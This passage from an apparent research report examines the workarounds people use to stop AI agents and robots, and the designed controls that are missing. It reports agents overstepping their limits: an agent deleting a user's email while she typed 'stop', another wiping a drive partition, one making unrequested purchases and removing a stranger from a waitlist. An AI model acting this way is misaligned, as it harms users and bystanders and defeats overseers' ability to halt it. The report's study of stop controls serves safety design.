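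### Instructions that include a way to recover

Written guidance works better in some roles than in others. *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) used written guidance to help agents complete repetitive tasks on websites, such as searching for flights. Agents often failed at these tasks through small errors. One agent tried to add adult travelers by pressing the button for children.

ReUseIt has an agent attempt a task several times with variations, then turns the successes and failures into a written workflow. Besides the main steps, the workflow describes what the page should look like at important points and what to do if it looks different. For the travelers, the workflow might include a step to check the number of adults before searching and correct it if it is wrong. Across 15 tasks, the success rate rose from 24.2 to 70.1 percent.

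The checks and recovery steps may not explain all of the improvement. In an earlier test on six tasks, agents succeeded 27.9 percent of the time with only the request, 61.4 percent with a record of a successful run and 68.1 percent with a general plan. Much of the benefit seems to come from having any method that had worked before.

These gains are far larger than any Gloaguen and colleagues found for rules files. One likely reason is that each workflow came from attempts at the same kind of task, while a rules file has to cover a whole project. The workflows also told agents how to reach a goal they were already pursuing, so the results are weak evidence that a written rule will stop an agent from doing something.

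Writing such guidance by hand is slow. Six people who used language models daily spent about 15 minutes finding the faults in three failed runs and about another 15 minutes writing advice for the agent. In a separate study with nine users, ReUseIt's agent needed less guidance than two alternatives and completed more tasks.

### How professional developers keep agents in check

Professional developers combine several of these precautions and do much of their work before the agent writes any code. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) describes two developers who built plans of more than 70 steps with their agents but had the agents carry out only a few steps at a time. This limits how far a run can go wrong before someone looks at it. Survey respondents still modified the agents' code about half the time.

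*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes similar habits. Developers had agents help write the plan to expose hidden assumptions early, and some compared plans from several agents and treated disagreements as signs of a gap. Developers also kept the plan visible during the run rather than relying on the agent to remember it from the first message. One developer called agents "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time".

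How much it helps to ask for a plan depends on how well the user can judge it. *Waypoint* (2026), which studies how developers review plans, cites earlier research in which experienced developers kept control by delegating in detail, while novices swung between relying on agents too much and avoiding them. A novice may approve a bad plan because nothing in it looks wrong to them. The agent also may not follow a good plan, as the Reddit complaints about abandoned plans show.

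Checking every change afterwards catches some of what the plan missed, but it becomes impractical as agents write more. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000. At 400 lines an hour, reading a week's code would take 25 to 50 hours. Reading only the list of changed files takes a minute or two. This would reveal an edit in a folder the agent had no reason to touch, but not a bad edit in a folder it was meant to change.

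## What do these workarounds show is missing from designed controls?

These workarounds suggest that many AI systems lack a stop that works without the model's cooperation, a control that bystanders can use, a signal that a stop has taken effect, an option between full operation and shutdown, and a way to undo what the system did. A workaround doesn't prove that a control is missing, though, because people also improvise when they don't know a good control exists.

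### What 695 incidents show

The broadest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, who classified 695 incidents by what went wrong between people and agents. They searched two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They looked for 98 agent products by name, for an "agentic" tag, and for "agent" or "bot" in the title. Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. They read the news reports about each candidate and excluded 255, just over half of them because the system was not an agent.

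Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include some chatbots and smart speakers, so Bing Chat and the Echo in Pinneberg are both in the collection. The researchers coded 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning the user was involved at each step, and 242 as high autonomy, meaning the agent made decisions and acted on them itself.

The search missed a fair number of incidents. When the researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 in total:

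2,775 × 23 ÷ 280 ≈ 228

The collection therefore probably contains about three-quarters of the eligible incidents. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the omissions affect the counts more than the list of failures.

To build that list, two researchers described what had broken down in 200 incidents, grouped the descriptions and revised the groups more than 16 times. They then coded 139 incidents separately to see whether they agreed. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance and has a perfect score of 1. Kappa for the 12 failure modes ranged from 0.74 to 0.93. They divided the remaining 556 incidents between them.

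The table first lists the five modes that arise while the agent is working, then the four that arise once something has gone wrong, and then the three that arise over time. One incident can involve several modes, so the counts add up to more than 695.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or what role it has | 88 | 63 | 25 |
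| Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | Users can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | The agent does more than the user asked | 261 | 170 | 91 |
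| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects something else | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | People see the problem but have no time to prevent its effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a human doesn't restore control | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | People can't undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |
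| Accumulated behavioral drift | The agent's behavior moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission given for one purpose extends to others | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | Users come to rely on the agent for support or judgment | 54 | 49 | 5 |

These counts describe reported incidents and don't show how common each failure is. Public databases may over-represent severe cases, consumer products and incidents covered in English-language news, and they rarely include failures that a company caught internally. The underlying reports also differ in places, for example on how many emails Summer Yue lost, which Wang and colleagues put at more than 200.

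The comparison between low and high autonomy needs similar caution because it is partly a comparison between old products and new ones. The collection covers 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent. Still, it is plausible that 54 of the 60 cases with no timely intervention involved high autonomy, since an agent working alone can finish before anyone reacts.

### Regaining control from outside

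Insufficient control, failed intervention and no effective repair concern whether a user can limit an action beforehand, stop it while it is happening and reverse it afterward. In all three groups, Wang and colleagues found that people could easily hand authority to an agent but had few ways to limit it. The channel people had used to direct the system could not halt it, so those who regained control generally did so from outside the interaction, as the police did in Pinneberg and Yue did at her Mac mini.

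The researchers support this finding with examples but don't count how often it happened. Their sources also make conversation look less effective as a control than it is, because nobody reports an incident when an agent stops as soon as its user types "stop". The incidents support the narrower conclusion that people often have no other designed control within reach when conversation fails, which is still important for emergencies.

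The controls that did exist were often all-or-nothing. When Make Design, a tool in Figma's design software, kept reproducing Apple's Weather app from generic requests, Figma disabled the whole feature. Microsoft's limit on the length of Bing conversations applied to everyone.

Wang and colleagues therefore argue for controls between full delegation and shutdown. One of their examples is Operator, an OpenAI agent that could use websites. A journalist asked it to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. If he had been able to limit it to reporting what it found, it would have given him a list without buying anything.

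Approval prompts seem less promising, at least as the only safeguard. An agent can skip the prompt, or the product may not have one for the action that matters. Users may also approve everything without reading it. An agent can even inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to check its actions, as the Kiro outage showed.

They also argue that lowering an agent's autonomy changes how it fails rather than preventing failures, since all 12 failure modes occurred at both levels of autonomy. This part of the argument is weaker because a failure mode can occur at both levels and still be much rarer or less harmful at one of them, and the incident counts can't rule that out.

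Cohoon (2026), a user experience researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, traces the idea that people need a way out to a 1990 paper by Molich and Nielsen, which advised designers to "provide clearly marked exits". She applies this advice to AI with stop buttons, branching conversations and version control, which lets programmers return to an earlier state of their code. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 106 studies, similarly recommends that users be able to override an agent or adjust its initiative at any point, and that the agent share the work of recovering from errors. The two Carnegie Mellon papers come from the same four researchers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

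### Five gaps

#### A stop that depends on the model

Killing an agent's process stops it in a way that doesn't depend on the model's response. Designed controls can do this too, as the stop commands in OpenClaw and Claude Code show, but they have to be available wherever the user gives instructions. Yue could direct her agent from her phone, so she needed a dependable way to stop it from there. The control should also end background commands.

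#### No control for bystanders

People who put traffic cones on robotaxis and the police who visited the flat in Pinneberg controlled systems they had no account or app for, because they could physically reach the car and the speaker. People affected by software often lack that option. In one incident Wang and colleagues describe, an agent exploring a booking system took someone with no connection to it or its user off a waitlist. When asked to undo this, the agent reported that it could not restore the person's place.

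For a machine, the missing control could be a marked stop button on the outside or a direct line to someone who can move it. For a software agent, it might be a contact address attached to its actions, so that the person affected could at least find out who was responsible. Using the address would be slower than using a cone, but an instant stop could also let a stranger interrupt work that was going well.

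#### No sign that the stop has arrived

Repeating "stop", as Yue did, is reasonable when someone can't tell whether a message is waiting in a queue, has reached the model and had no effect, or has stopped one command but not another. Each case needs a different response. The user might wait a few seconds if the message is about to arrive, but should switch to another method at once if the model has received it and carried on.

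The software would need to show separately that it has received the stop request, that it is stopping and that everything has ended, instead of showing a single "message delivered" mark. It should also list anything still running. This information has to come from the software that runs the commands rather than from the model's reply.

#### Nothing between on and off

Some users want most of what a system does and use a workaround to remove one part. Tape over a camera leaves the rest of the device working. A box in a doorway keeps a robot vacuum out of one room, and a read-only password lets an agent look at a database without changing it.

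Controls that make a system pause, work more slowly or report without acting would meet many of these needs, as would separate limits on spending, deleting and sending. But few people would set 40 switches correctly. Limits on the actions that are hardest to reverse would probably provide most of the benefit.

#### No undo

People copy a folder before letting an agent tidy it because they don't expect to be able to undo its changes. Starting a new chat serves roughly the same purpose in conversations.

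Undo is harder to add than a stop button because it depends on what the action leaves behind. Google's programming agent, Antigravity, was clearing one project's cache, a store of temporary files, when it ran a command that deleted an entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. An undo button would have had nothing to restore unless the software had moved the files somewhere recoverable or saved a copy before running the command.

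Some actions cannot be fully undone. An Australian telecommunications company's bot kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake, despite attempts by staff to stop it. Stopping the bot could not recover the time of technicians who had already set out. For actions like these, the closest substitute for an undo is a short delay before they take effect.

| Technique | Gap | Designed control that would fill it |
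|---|---|---|
| Killing an agent's process | The stop depends on the model | A stop that the software enforces, available wherever the user gives instructions |
| Putting a cone on a robotaxi | Bystanders have no control | A marked external control, or a contact who can act at once |
| Typing "stop" again in capitals | Nobody can tell whether the stop has arrived | Separate signals for received, stopping and stopped, with a list of anything still running |
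| Taping over a camera; using a read-only password | There is nothing between on and off | A pause, a report-only mode and limits on particular actions |
| Copying files before a run | There is no undo | Automatic restore points, and a delay before irreversible actions |

### What laws and standards require

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act will require a stop control only for "high-risk" AI, a legal category that includes many systems used in areas such as hiring and policing. The people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to halt it in a safe state through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and to disregard, override or reverse its output.

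The words "safe state" matter for machines like the humanoid at Haidilao, which could fall on someone if it lost power. Article 14 also partly closes the gap in feedback, because overseers must be able to monitor the system and detect problems. But it sets no time limit for stopping and doesn't specifically require confirmation that a stop has worked. Reversing an output also may not undo its effects. An employer can reverse an automated rejection, for example, but the applicant may have taken another job by then.

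Article 14 gives these powers only to people assigned to oversee the system, so bystanders get no control. California's rules for robotaxis go further and give powers to emergency officials, but not to the public. Most personal assistants are unlikely to count as high-risk, so Article 14 would probably not cover an agent that someone uses to sort their own email.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two dates for Article 14:

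- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III.
- 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it is part of certain regulated products.

Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027. The EU postponed these rules partly because the technical standards companies need were late. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

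The same regulation moves machinery, which includes many robots, out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission adds them, it is unclear how the safe-halt requirement will apply to humanoid robots.

ISO 13850, the international standard on emergency stops for machinery, requires the emergency stop to be available at all times and to take priority over the machine's other functions. A single human action must trigger it, and it must stay engaged until someone resets it by hand. Resetting it must not restart the machine. The emergency stop may back up guards and other protection but must not replace them.

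Much of this would suit software agents, although the standard doesn't cover them. A stop that stays engaged would prevent an agent from resuming when its internet connection returns or another program restarts it. The principle that a single action should stop the machine is also useful for judging a robot's controls. AgiBot's three-button combination for the X2 seems a poor fit with that principle, as does an app button that needs confirmation.

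### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should respond when someone tries to stop them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favors good judgment over strict rules, but it is firm that Claude should not use illegitimate means to prevent an appropriate principal from stopping an action or pausing the model. A principal is someone whose instructions Claude is meant to act on, such as Anthropic, a business that builds a product with Claude, or a user. Claude may still object to an instruction, much as a conscientious objector would.

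Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine human control, even though it recognizes that an AI with good values might keep going if it were confident that its action was good for humanity. This makes sense because the person pressing stop usually can't check whether the model's confidence is justified, and a mistaken model could be just as confident.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a new principle that models should cooperate when humans monitor, correct or stop them. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use judgment where instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to "human intent and oversight". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026),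 OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

The new principle may change less than it seems to. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the new version with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Its main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. Stopping can be difficult too. If a user types "stop" while an agent is moving a database, an immediate halt could leave half the records in each place. The agent might do less damage by finishing the current batch, but a user whose agent is deleting their email would want it to stop immediately.

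Both companies' rules cover what a model does after it receives a request. They don't help while a message is waiting in a queue, and they don't give bystanders a way to control the model. The rules are worth having, but a model may not follow them, so a stop enforced by software is still necessary.

### When a workaround has another cause

Not every workaround calls for a new feature. Replit's rollback, Waymo's pull-over button and perhaps an emergency stop at Haidilao were available, but users didn't realize at first that they could use them. In the Haidilao case, TechCentral.ie allows for both a missing control and poor training, arguing that turning a robot off should be "obvious, immediate, and practiced" and that staff training should assume customers will do foolish things.

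A workaround shows that a control is missing if no designed control could have done the job from where the person was, in the time they had. In that case, reading the manual would not have helped. The firefighters who reached a Waymo employee and still could not get the car to move were in this position.

If a suitable control did exist, a drill can help to separate poor training from poor design. Suppose 20 restaurant workers try to stop a dancing robot within ten seconds, under three conditions:

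| Condition | Workers who succeed |
|---|---|
| No training, existing controls | 4 of 20 |
| A ten-minute lesson, existing controls | 18 of 20 |
| No training, one large button | 17 of 20 |

With these invented results, both explanations would be correct, because either the lesson or the button would have prevented most of the failures. The choice between them depends on who will need the control. A restaurant can train its staff, although it should repeat the drill after a few months to see what they remember. A control for diners has to work without a lesson, because the restaurant can't train every diner. If only six workers had succeeded after the lesson, the existing controls would clearly be the main problem.

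Training users also overlaps with designing the agent. Zhu and colleagues treat explaining an agent's abilities and limits as part of its design, and cite research on teaching people about conversational breakdowns before they encounter one. If nobody reads the manual, the product may be at fault as well as the user. An agent that shows new users how to stop it, and has them practice once before their first run, would depend much less on the manual.

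When a technique rests on a mistaken folk theory, the test is whether it works better than simply trying again. Threatening a chatbot generally doesn't, so the habit isn't evidence that chatbots need a control for threats. The wrong answer that provoked the threat is still a failure, but designers can learn little from the threat about how to fix it. Starting a new chat is much better evidence of a missing control, because in experiments it works better than continuing a confused one.

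Even a technique that works can have several causes, so developers may need to study how people use it as closely as Koppel and colleagues studied hospital barcode workarounds.

Workarounds can also fail to reveal serious gaps. Nobody improvised a way to stop the deletion at PocketOS, because it took nine seconds. People also can't work around a failure they haven't noticed, and Wang and colleagues counted 152 incidents in which an error went undetected until it had affected something else. A developer who studied only users' workarounds would learn mostly about failures slow and visible enough for people to respond to.

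Incident databases could supply some of the missing information, but the two that Wang and colleagues used don't record how many actions an agent took after the last human input, whether it passed an approval step or whether anyone could undo the result. The researchers suggest adding such details. They also suggest testing the same model on the same task under different setups and checking each time whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone a failure. A developer could run that test before release.

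## Which techniques have developers made official, and how well did it work?

Developers have turned at least three common techniques into features: typing "stop", saving the work before an agent changes it, and telling the agent to plan before it acts. These features can be more dependable than the habits they are based on, because they are mostly enforced by ordinary software. But each covers less than its name suggests, and there is almost no published research on whether they prevent harm.

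### OpenClaw's stop phrases

OpenClaw's software already recognized six stop words before the inbox incident: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The record of a later code change, *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, shows both the old list and the new one. The old code ignored capitalization and surrounding spaces, but otherwise the message had to match a stop word exactly. If Summer Yue was running that code, "stop" alone would have ended the run, as commenters told her, but "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" would not have. Even "stop!" would have failed because of the exclamation mark.

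The change added 14 phrases, including two of Yue's three. It left out the third, "do not do that", and one of its tests checked that this phrase did not stop the agent. Version 2026.2.24 later added the phrase, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). That version also accepts punctuation at the end, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!", and stop words in languages including Spanish, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic.

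The release notes don't mention Yue, but "stop don't do anything" probably came from her. The timing fits too, since the Openclaw Newsletter of 25 February 2026 covers both the incident and the release.

The software processes each message before the model receives it. It converts the text to lower case, reduces repeated spaces to one, straightens curly apostrophes and removes punctuation from the end. Then it checks whether the whole message is on the list.

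| Message | After tidying | On the list? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP OPENCLAW!!! | stop openclaw | Yes | The software ends the run |
| Do not do that. | do not do that | Yes | The software ends the run |
| Please do not do that | please do not do that | No | The message goes to the agent as ordinary text |

OpenClaw (2026) deliberately does not treat "please do not do that" as a stop command, and its tests from April check for this. Adding "please" therefore turns a command into a request that the model may or may not follow. A comma can have the same effect. The February code removes punctuation only from the end of a message, so "Stop, don't do anything" would not match.

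Exact matching keeps a message like "add a stop in Denver to my trip" from ending the run, but it also misses any stop request the developers did not think of. "Stop deleting my email" isn't on the list, though it is a natural thing to type in Yue's position.

When a message matches, the software also clears any queued messages and stops the main agent's helper agents, along with any helpers they started. If a message sent before the stop arrives late, the software skips it. The reply includes the number of helpers stopped, which gives the user some confirmation that the command worked. Stopping commands that are running in the background still takes a separate request.

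#### The disappearance of "wait"

"Wait" was on the February list and in the April tests, but OpenClaw's September 2026 documentation lists "halt" instead. The reason is unknown. The software may still accept "wait", since the documentation is incomplete. For example, it leaves out Portuguese, which the February release notes include.

Treating "wait" as a stop command has a drawback. People often send it on its own to pause the agent while they type a detail they forgot, but the software ends the run.

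Whether a phrase belongs on the list depends on what its senders usually mean and on the cost of each kind of mistake. It is worth including if:

share who want a stop × cost of missing it > share who don't × cost of a false alarm

Suppose 100 people send "wait", and 20 of them want the run to end. If OpenClaw ignored those 20 and each spent 10 minutes cleaning up, they would lose 200 minutes in total. If it stopped for everyone, the other 80 would have to restart the agent. At two minutes per restart, they would lose 160 minutes, so "wait" should remain a stop command, but at three minutes they would lose 240, and it should be removed. These numbers are invented, and OpenClaw would need real ones from its users to decide.

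The calculation assumes that the software can only end the run or let it continue. If "wait" paused the agent instead, a false alarm would delay the run by a few seconds, and the phrase would almost certainly be worth including.

OpenClaw's tests confirm that the listed phrases match, but they don't measure how often people in trouble type something else, and there seems to be no published figure for that. After recognizing a command, a system still has to stop the work. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that official pause, cancel and timeout features in six agent frameworks (ready-made software for building agents) did not always stop work already under way.

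### Saving before each step: checkpoints and rewind

Programmers who let an agent change their code often save the project first, usually as a commit in Git, a version control program. The university tutorial *Claude Code*, from Gnosis Research Center, calls version control "your safety net" and recommends committing "early and often", but people forget to do this.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code now automatically saves a checkpoint of the code before each message the user sends. Pressing Esc twice with an empty message box opens a menu of earlier messages, and the user can rewind the files, the conversation or both to the one they pick. Rewinding the conversation is an official version of a folk technique, going back to where a chat was still on track.

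Rewinding covers fewer changes than a commit does:

| What changed | Can rewinding restore it? | Can a Git commit restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| A file the agent altered with its editing tools | Yes | Yes, if the commit included it |
| A file the agent deleted with a typed command | No | Yes, if the commit included it |
| A file altered by a subagent, a helper that the agent started | Usually not | Yes, if the commit included it |
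| A file altered by the user or another program | Usually not | Yes, if the commit included it |
| A record in a remote database | No | No |

The gap for typed commands matters most because agents often delete files that way. For example, rewinding would not have restored the drive partition that Google's Antigravity deleted. Checkpoints also skip linked files, which may share their contents with files elsewhere. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for only the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

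Anthropic discloses most of this. One page describes checkpoints as "not a replacement for version control", and a page for developers, *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, has a prominent warning about commands. Someone who has only used the menu may not have seen either page.

#### When undoing removes somebody else's work

Restoring an earlier version can also erase good changes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake while editing a report at 10:00, a colleague corrects another paragraph at 11:00, and the user restores the 9:59 version at noon. This removes the colleague's correction along with the agent's mistake.

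*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested this with small text files. Restoring the whole saved file erased the later edits in both scenarios where somebody had changed the file after the agent. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, kept the later edits if they were in a different paragraph from the agent's. If the edits overlapped, it left the decision to a person.

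They found similar problems in databases. Deleting a table that an agent had created seemed to undo the change perfectly, because the database looked just as it had at the start, but it also erased a row that someone had added in the meantime. In Git, undoing a commit made partway through a merge (the joining of two versions of a project) did not fully restore the unfinished merge. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe particular weaknesses and did not test Claude Code's rewind, so the results don't show how often it would fail.

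*EvoUndo* (2026) reports an even starker result for agents that modify the software they run on. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 tasks, which required undoing one change while keeping a valid later one. This was almost inevitable, because restoring a full snapshot discards everything that came after it. Saving only the values that the first change touched worked better, but it requires knowing which values those are.

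Undo is even rarer for actions outside the user's own files. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back. Fewer could reverse something like a payment. Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that connect agents to other programs and services. They put 115 of the 203 tools that do more than read in the least reversible of their five classes. These labels are rough, since only 75 of 148 ratings matched them when one of the researchers reviewed a sample with AI help.

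There seems to be no published test of whether people lose less work when they have rewind. The closest evidence on rewinding conversations is the experiment with a branching tool, which improved answers only slightly.

### "Don't write any code yet": plan mode

Plan mode started as an instruction that programmers typed, asking an agent to read the relevant files but not write any code yet. Anthropic included this instruction in its early advice on Claude Code, among patterns that it said had emerged from users. In a later version of that advice, *Best Practices for Claude Code*, the same step is to "Enter Plan Mode".

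In plan mode, Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves a plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The user switches modes with a key or a menu, and asking the model in chat to switch has no effect. This is more reliable than a typed request not to edit, because compaction can't drop the restriction and the agent can't treat it as optional. That reliability is especially important because, in the tests of AI contribution rules, agents were far worse at refraining from an action than at adding a required step.

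In plan mode, however, Claude Code may still run commands if a second model judges them acceptable, so part of the protection depends on a model. In sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions, even writes to protected files can go through without a prompt.

Plan mode makes an agent wait for approval, but it doesn't ensure that the plan is good, and it can't restore anything. Suppose an agent proposes to "remove unused images" from a website, and the user approves because that sounds harmless. The agent then mistakes 40 images for unused ones and deletes them with a command. Rewind can't bring them back, so someone using both features would still need a commit or a backup.

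"Plan mode" also means different things in different products. In Continue, another programming assistant, plan mode limits the built-in tools to reading. But according to Continue's *What is Plan mode?*, every outside tool the user has connected stays available. If one of those tools can send messages or change a database, the agent could do so in plan mode.

No published experiment appears to compare plan mode with the typed instruction. Researchers could easily give agents the same tasks under each condition, then count unauthorized edits and score the finished work. Plan mode should lead to fewer unauthorized edits almost by design, but it is less certain to improve the work.

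### Published instructions for disabling a robot

In July 2026 Satyress, a Californian company, published official advice on how to stop its rescue robot ThreeHalves, including by damaging it. An operator remotely controls the robot, which has four legs, a humanlike torso and attachments that include chainsaws. *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* reports that piercing the robot's shared air reservoirs makes it stop moving, and that brakes and pin locks are meant to immobilize it if a system fails. The company also says the robot is slow to get through a standard American doorway and can't turn around in some narrow hallways, which could help people escape.

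This makes more sense for a robot of this design than for the humanoid at Haidilao. 80 Level's *This robot is supposed to be a rescuer* quotes the company as saying that the joints have friction brakes, which keep the body stable without using power. With its brakes on, a four-legged robot can stay standing when its motors fail.

The main difficulty is getting close enough to pierce a reservoir on a moving robot that may be holding a chainsaw. NExT Lab's *Operational Health & Safety* tells users never to try to physically restrain the University of Melbourne's robot dog. A bystander could damage a robot from further away by shooting it, but according to the news report, a malfunction would not automatically make that legal.

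Publishing a machine's weak points also helps anyone who wants to sabotage it, which is a particular concern for a rescue robot. California avoided this problem with driverless cars by giving emergency crews a phone line and access to manual controls, rather than endorsing the use of traffic cones to stop the cars. For ThreeHalves, the risk of publishing seems acceptable because the machine could injure people who have no other way to stop it. But few of those people will have read the company's website, so clear markings on the robot would probably help more.

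Nobody can yet say how well the instructions work in an emergency. ThreeHalves is still in development and has no release date.

### Exits and emotion switches for humanlike AI

Chinese regulators want companies to give users official ways to end or cool down an emotional exchange. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI services that would require companion services to offer an easy exit and to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, whether by button or keyword.

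A rule like this could prevent the guilt-inducing replies to farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found on companion apps. The button is straightforward, but keywords raise the same problem as OpenClaw's list. If the software recognizes only "exit", it will miss "I should get some sleep". If it reacts to any mention of leaving, it may cut off someone describing how their partner left them.

On 2 December 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed an ethics standard for humanoid robots and opened it for comment from 3 to 9 December. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the standard would be mandatory and would require a one-click control for a robot's emotional mode. It would also ban robots from encouraging emotional dependence and require users to confirm any intimate contact in advance. AgiBot, which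 makes the X2, is among the companies helping to draft the standard.

The switch would add a setting between on and off. An elderly person could still use a robot to fetch things and give medication reminders, but turn off its displays of affection. At present, users of companion chatbots mostly have to ask for this in words, and some chatbots ignore the request.

How well a neutral-tone switch works will depend on what it changes. If it only instructs the model to sound neutral, it does no more than the user could by asking, and the model may become affectionate again, as Bing's chatbot did after Kevin Roose changed the subject. A stronger version would also remove the earlier affectionate messages from the context window, or run a separate model trained without the affectionate tone. But removing the messages could delete things the user wants the robot to remember.

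The ministry also has to decide who may switch the emotional mode on or off. The standard covers robots in childcare and elderly care, where a parent or carer might want the mode off and the child or patient might want it on. The standard is only a proposal, so there are no results to judge it by.

### Different commands for the same thing

Folk techniques tend to be loose, so people carry them from one product to another without much thought, but official commands are exact and each developer chooses its own. For example, the only default stop phrase in GoClaw, a similar agent program, is "STOP". GoClaw's *Panic Stop* explains that repeating the word also works and that users can add their own phrases.

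| What the user types during a run | OpenClaw | GoClaw, default settings | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | Ends the run | Ends the run | Waits in the queue |
| stop stop stop | Not a listed phrase | Ends the run | Waits in the queue |
| please stop | Ends the run | Not a listed phrase | Waits in the queue |
| esc | Ends the run | Not a listed phrase | Waits in the queue; the Esc key cancels the action |

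A person who has learned that "please stop" works in OpenClaw could type it in Claude Code and lose time. Custom phrases make this worse on shared systems, because someone using a colleague's agent may not know which words it accepts. Developers could avoid much of the confusion by agreeing on a few commands that always work, as machinery makers have done with the red emergency stop button. "Stop" alone is the obvious candidate, since OpenClaw and GoClaw already accept it.

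### When people trust the feature and drop the habit

An official feature has a big advantage over a habit because nobody has to remember it. But it can leave people worse off if it covers less than the habit did and leads them to give the habit up.

Suppose an agent damages files in 10 of every 1,000 runs, seven times through its editing tools and three times through commands. A programmer who remembers to commit before 80 percent of runs will be unprotected in about two of the 10 cases. One who relies on rewind alone will be unprotected in all three of the command cases. One who uses both will lose work only when a command does the damage and there was no commit:

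3 × 0.2 = 0.6 cases per 1,000 runs

With these invented figures, adding rewind to the habit of committing prevents more than two-thirds of the losses, while replacing the habit with rewind increases them by half. For a programmer who never commits, rewind would prevent seven losses out of 10. Rewind can therefore help beginners a lot but slightly harm careful users who come to trust it too much.

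Developers can reduce that harm by showing users the limits of rewinding when they rewind. Claude Code already does this for linked files by displaying how many files it skipped after a rewind. A similar message could list the commands the agent had run since the checkpoint and warn that rewinding had not reversed their effects.

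## When should developers remove a technique, and when leave it alone?

Developers should usually remove a technique if strangers can use it to harm others and a better control can replace it. They should usually leave it alone if it affects only the person using it, or if it still works when the software fails. Many techniques are harder to judge because the same action can protect one person and endanger another.

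A developer can formalize a technique by making it an official feature, patch it by removing it, or preserve it by knowingly leaving it in place. Preserving a technique takes some attention, because an unrelated update can break one that the developer has forgotten.

### When strangers use a technique against a passenger

In September 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco and demanded the phone number of Amina V., the passenger. KQED reports that a man had approached the car at a red light and that she asked the men to move. According to Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*, she later wrote that she loved Waymo but found the encounter scary, and that it lasted only a few minutes.

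The car stayed put because its path was blocked, the same behavior that firefighters relied on to protect their hoses.

A week earlier, people had spray-painted a Waymo for several minutes with a man trapped inside, according to SFist (2024). Vandals trapped three women in the same way that year, and in an attack in January 2026, a passenger could only stay on the phone with Waymo's support line and wait, Hoodline (2026) reports. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes another passenger left helpless while people vandalized the car. These reports don't show how often this happens, but they do show that it continued after the first wave of publicity.

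Patching the traffic cone technique would not have helped Amina V., because the men blocked the car with their bodies. Waymo can't patch that, since a car that kept driving at people in its path would be far more dangerous. It would be better to give passengers more control, such as a button that reaches someone who can back the car away and send its location to the police.

Passengers may need that control even when the car is moving. Anchorage Daily News (2024) describes how a passenger named Stephanie was riding home in a robotaxi when several young men began following it in their car, honking and yelling. She didn't know how to change the route. She called 911, but the dispatcher said they couldn't send a police car to a moving vehicle. "All the safety things then become unsafe if someone is following you," Stephanie said.

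### Other reasons to remove a technique

Some techniques, such as the false collision report that briefly stopped a Cruise car for a fire crew, depend on a fault. Fixing the fault removes the technique. In this case that is probably good, because false reports take up the time of staff who handle real collisions, but the crew would still need a way to stop the car.

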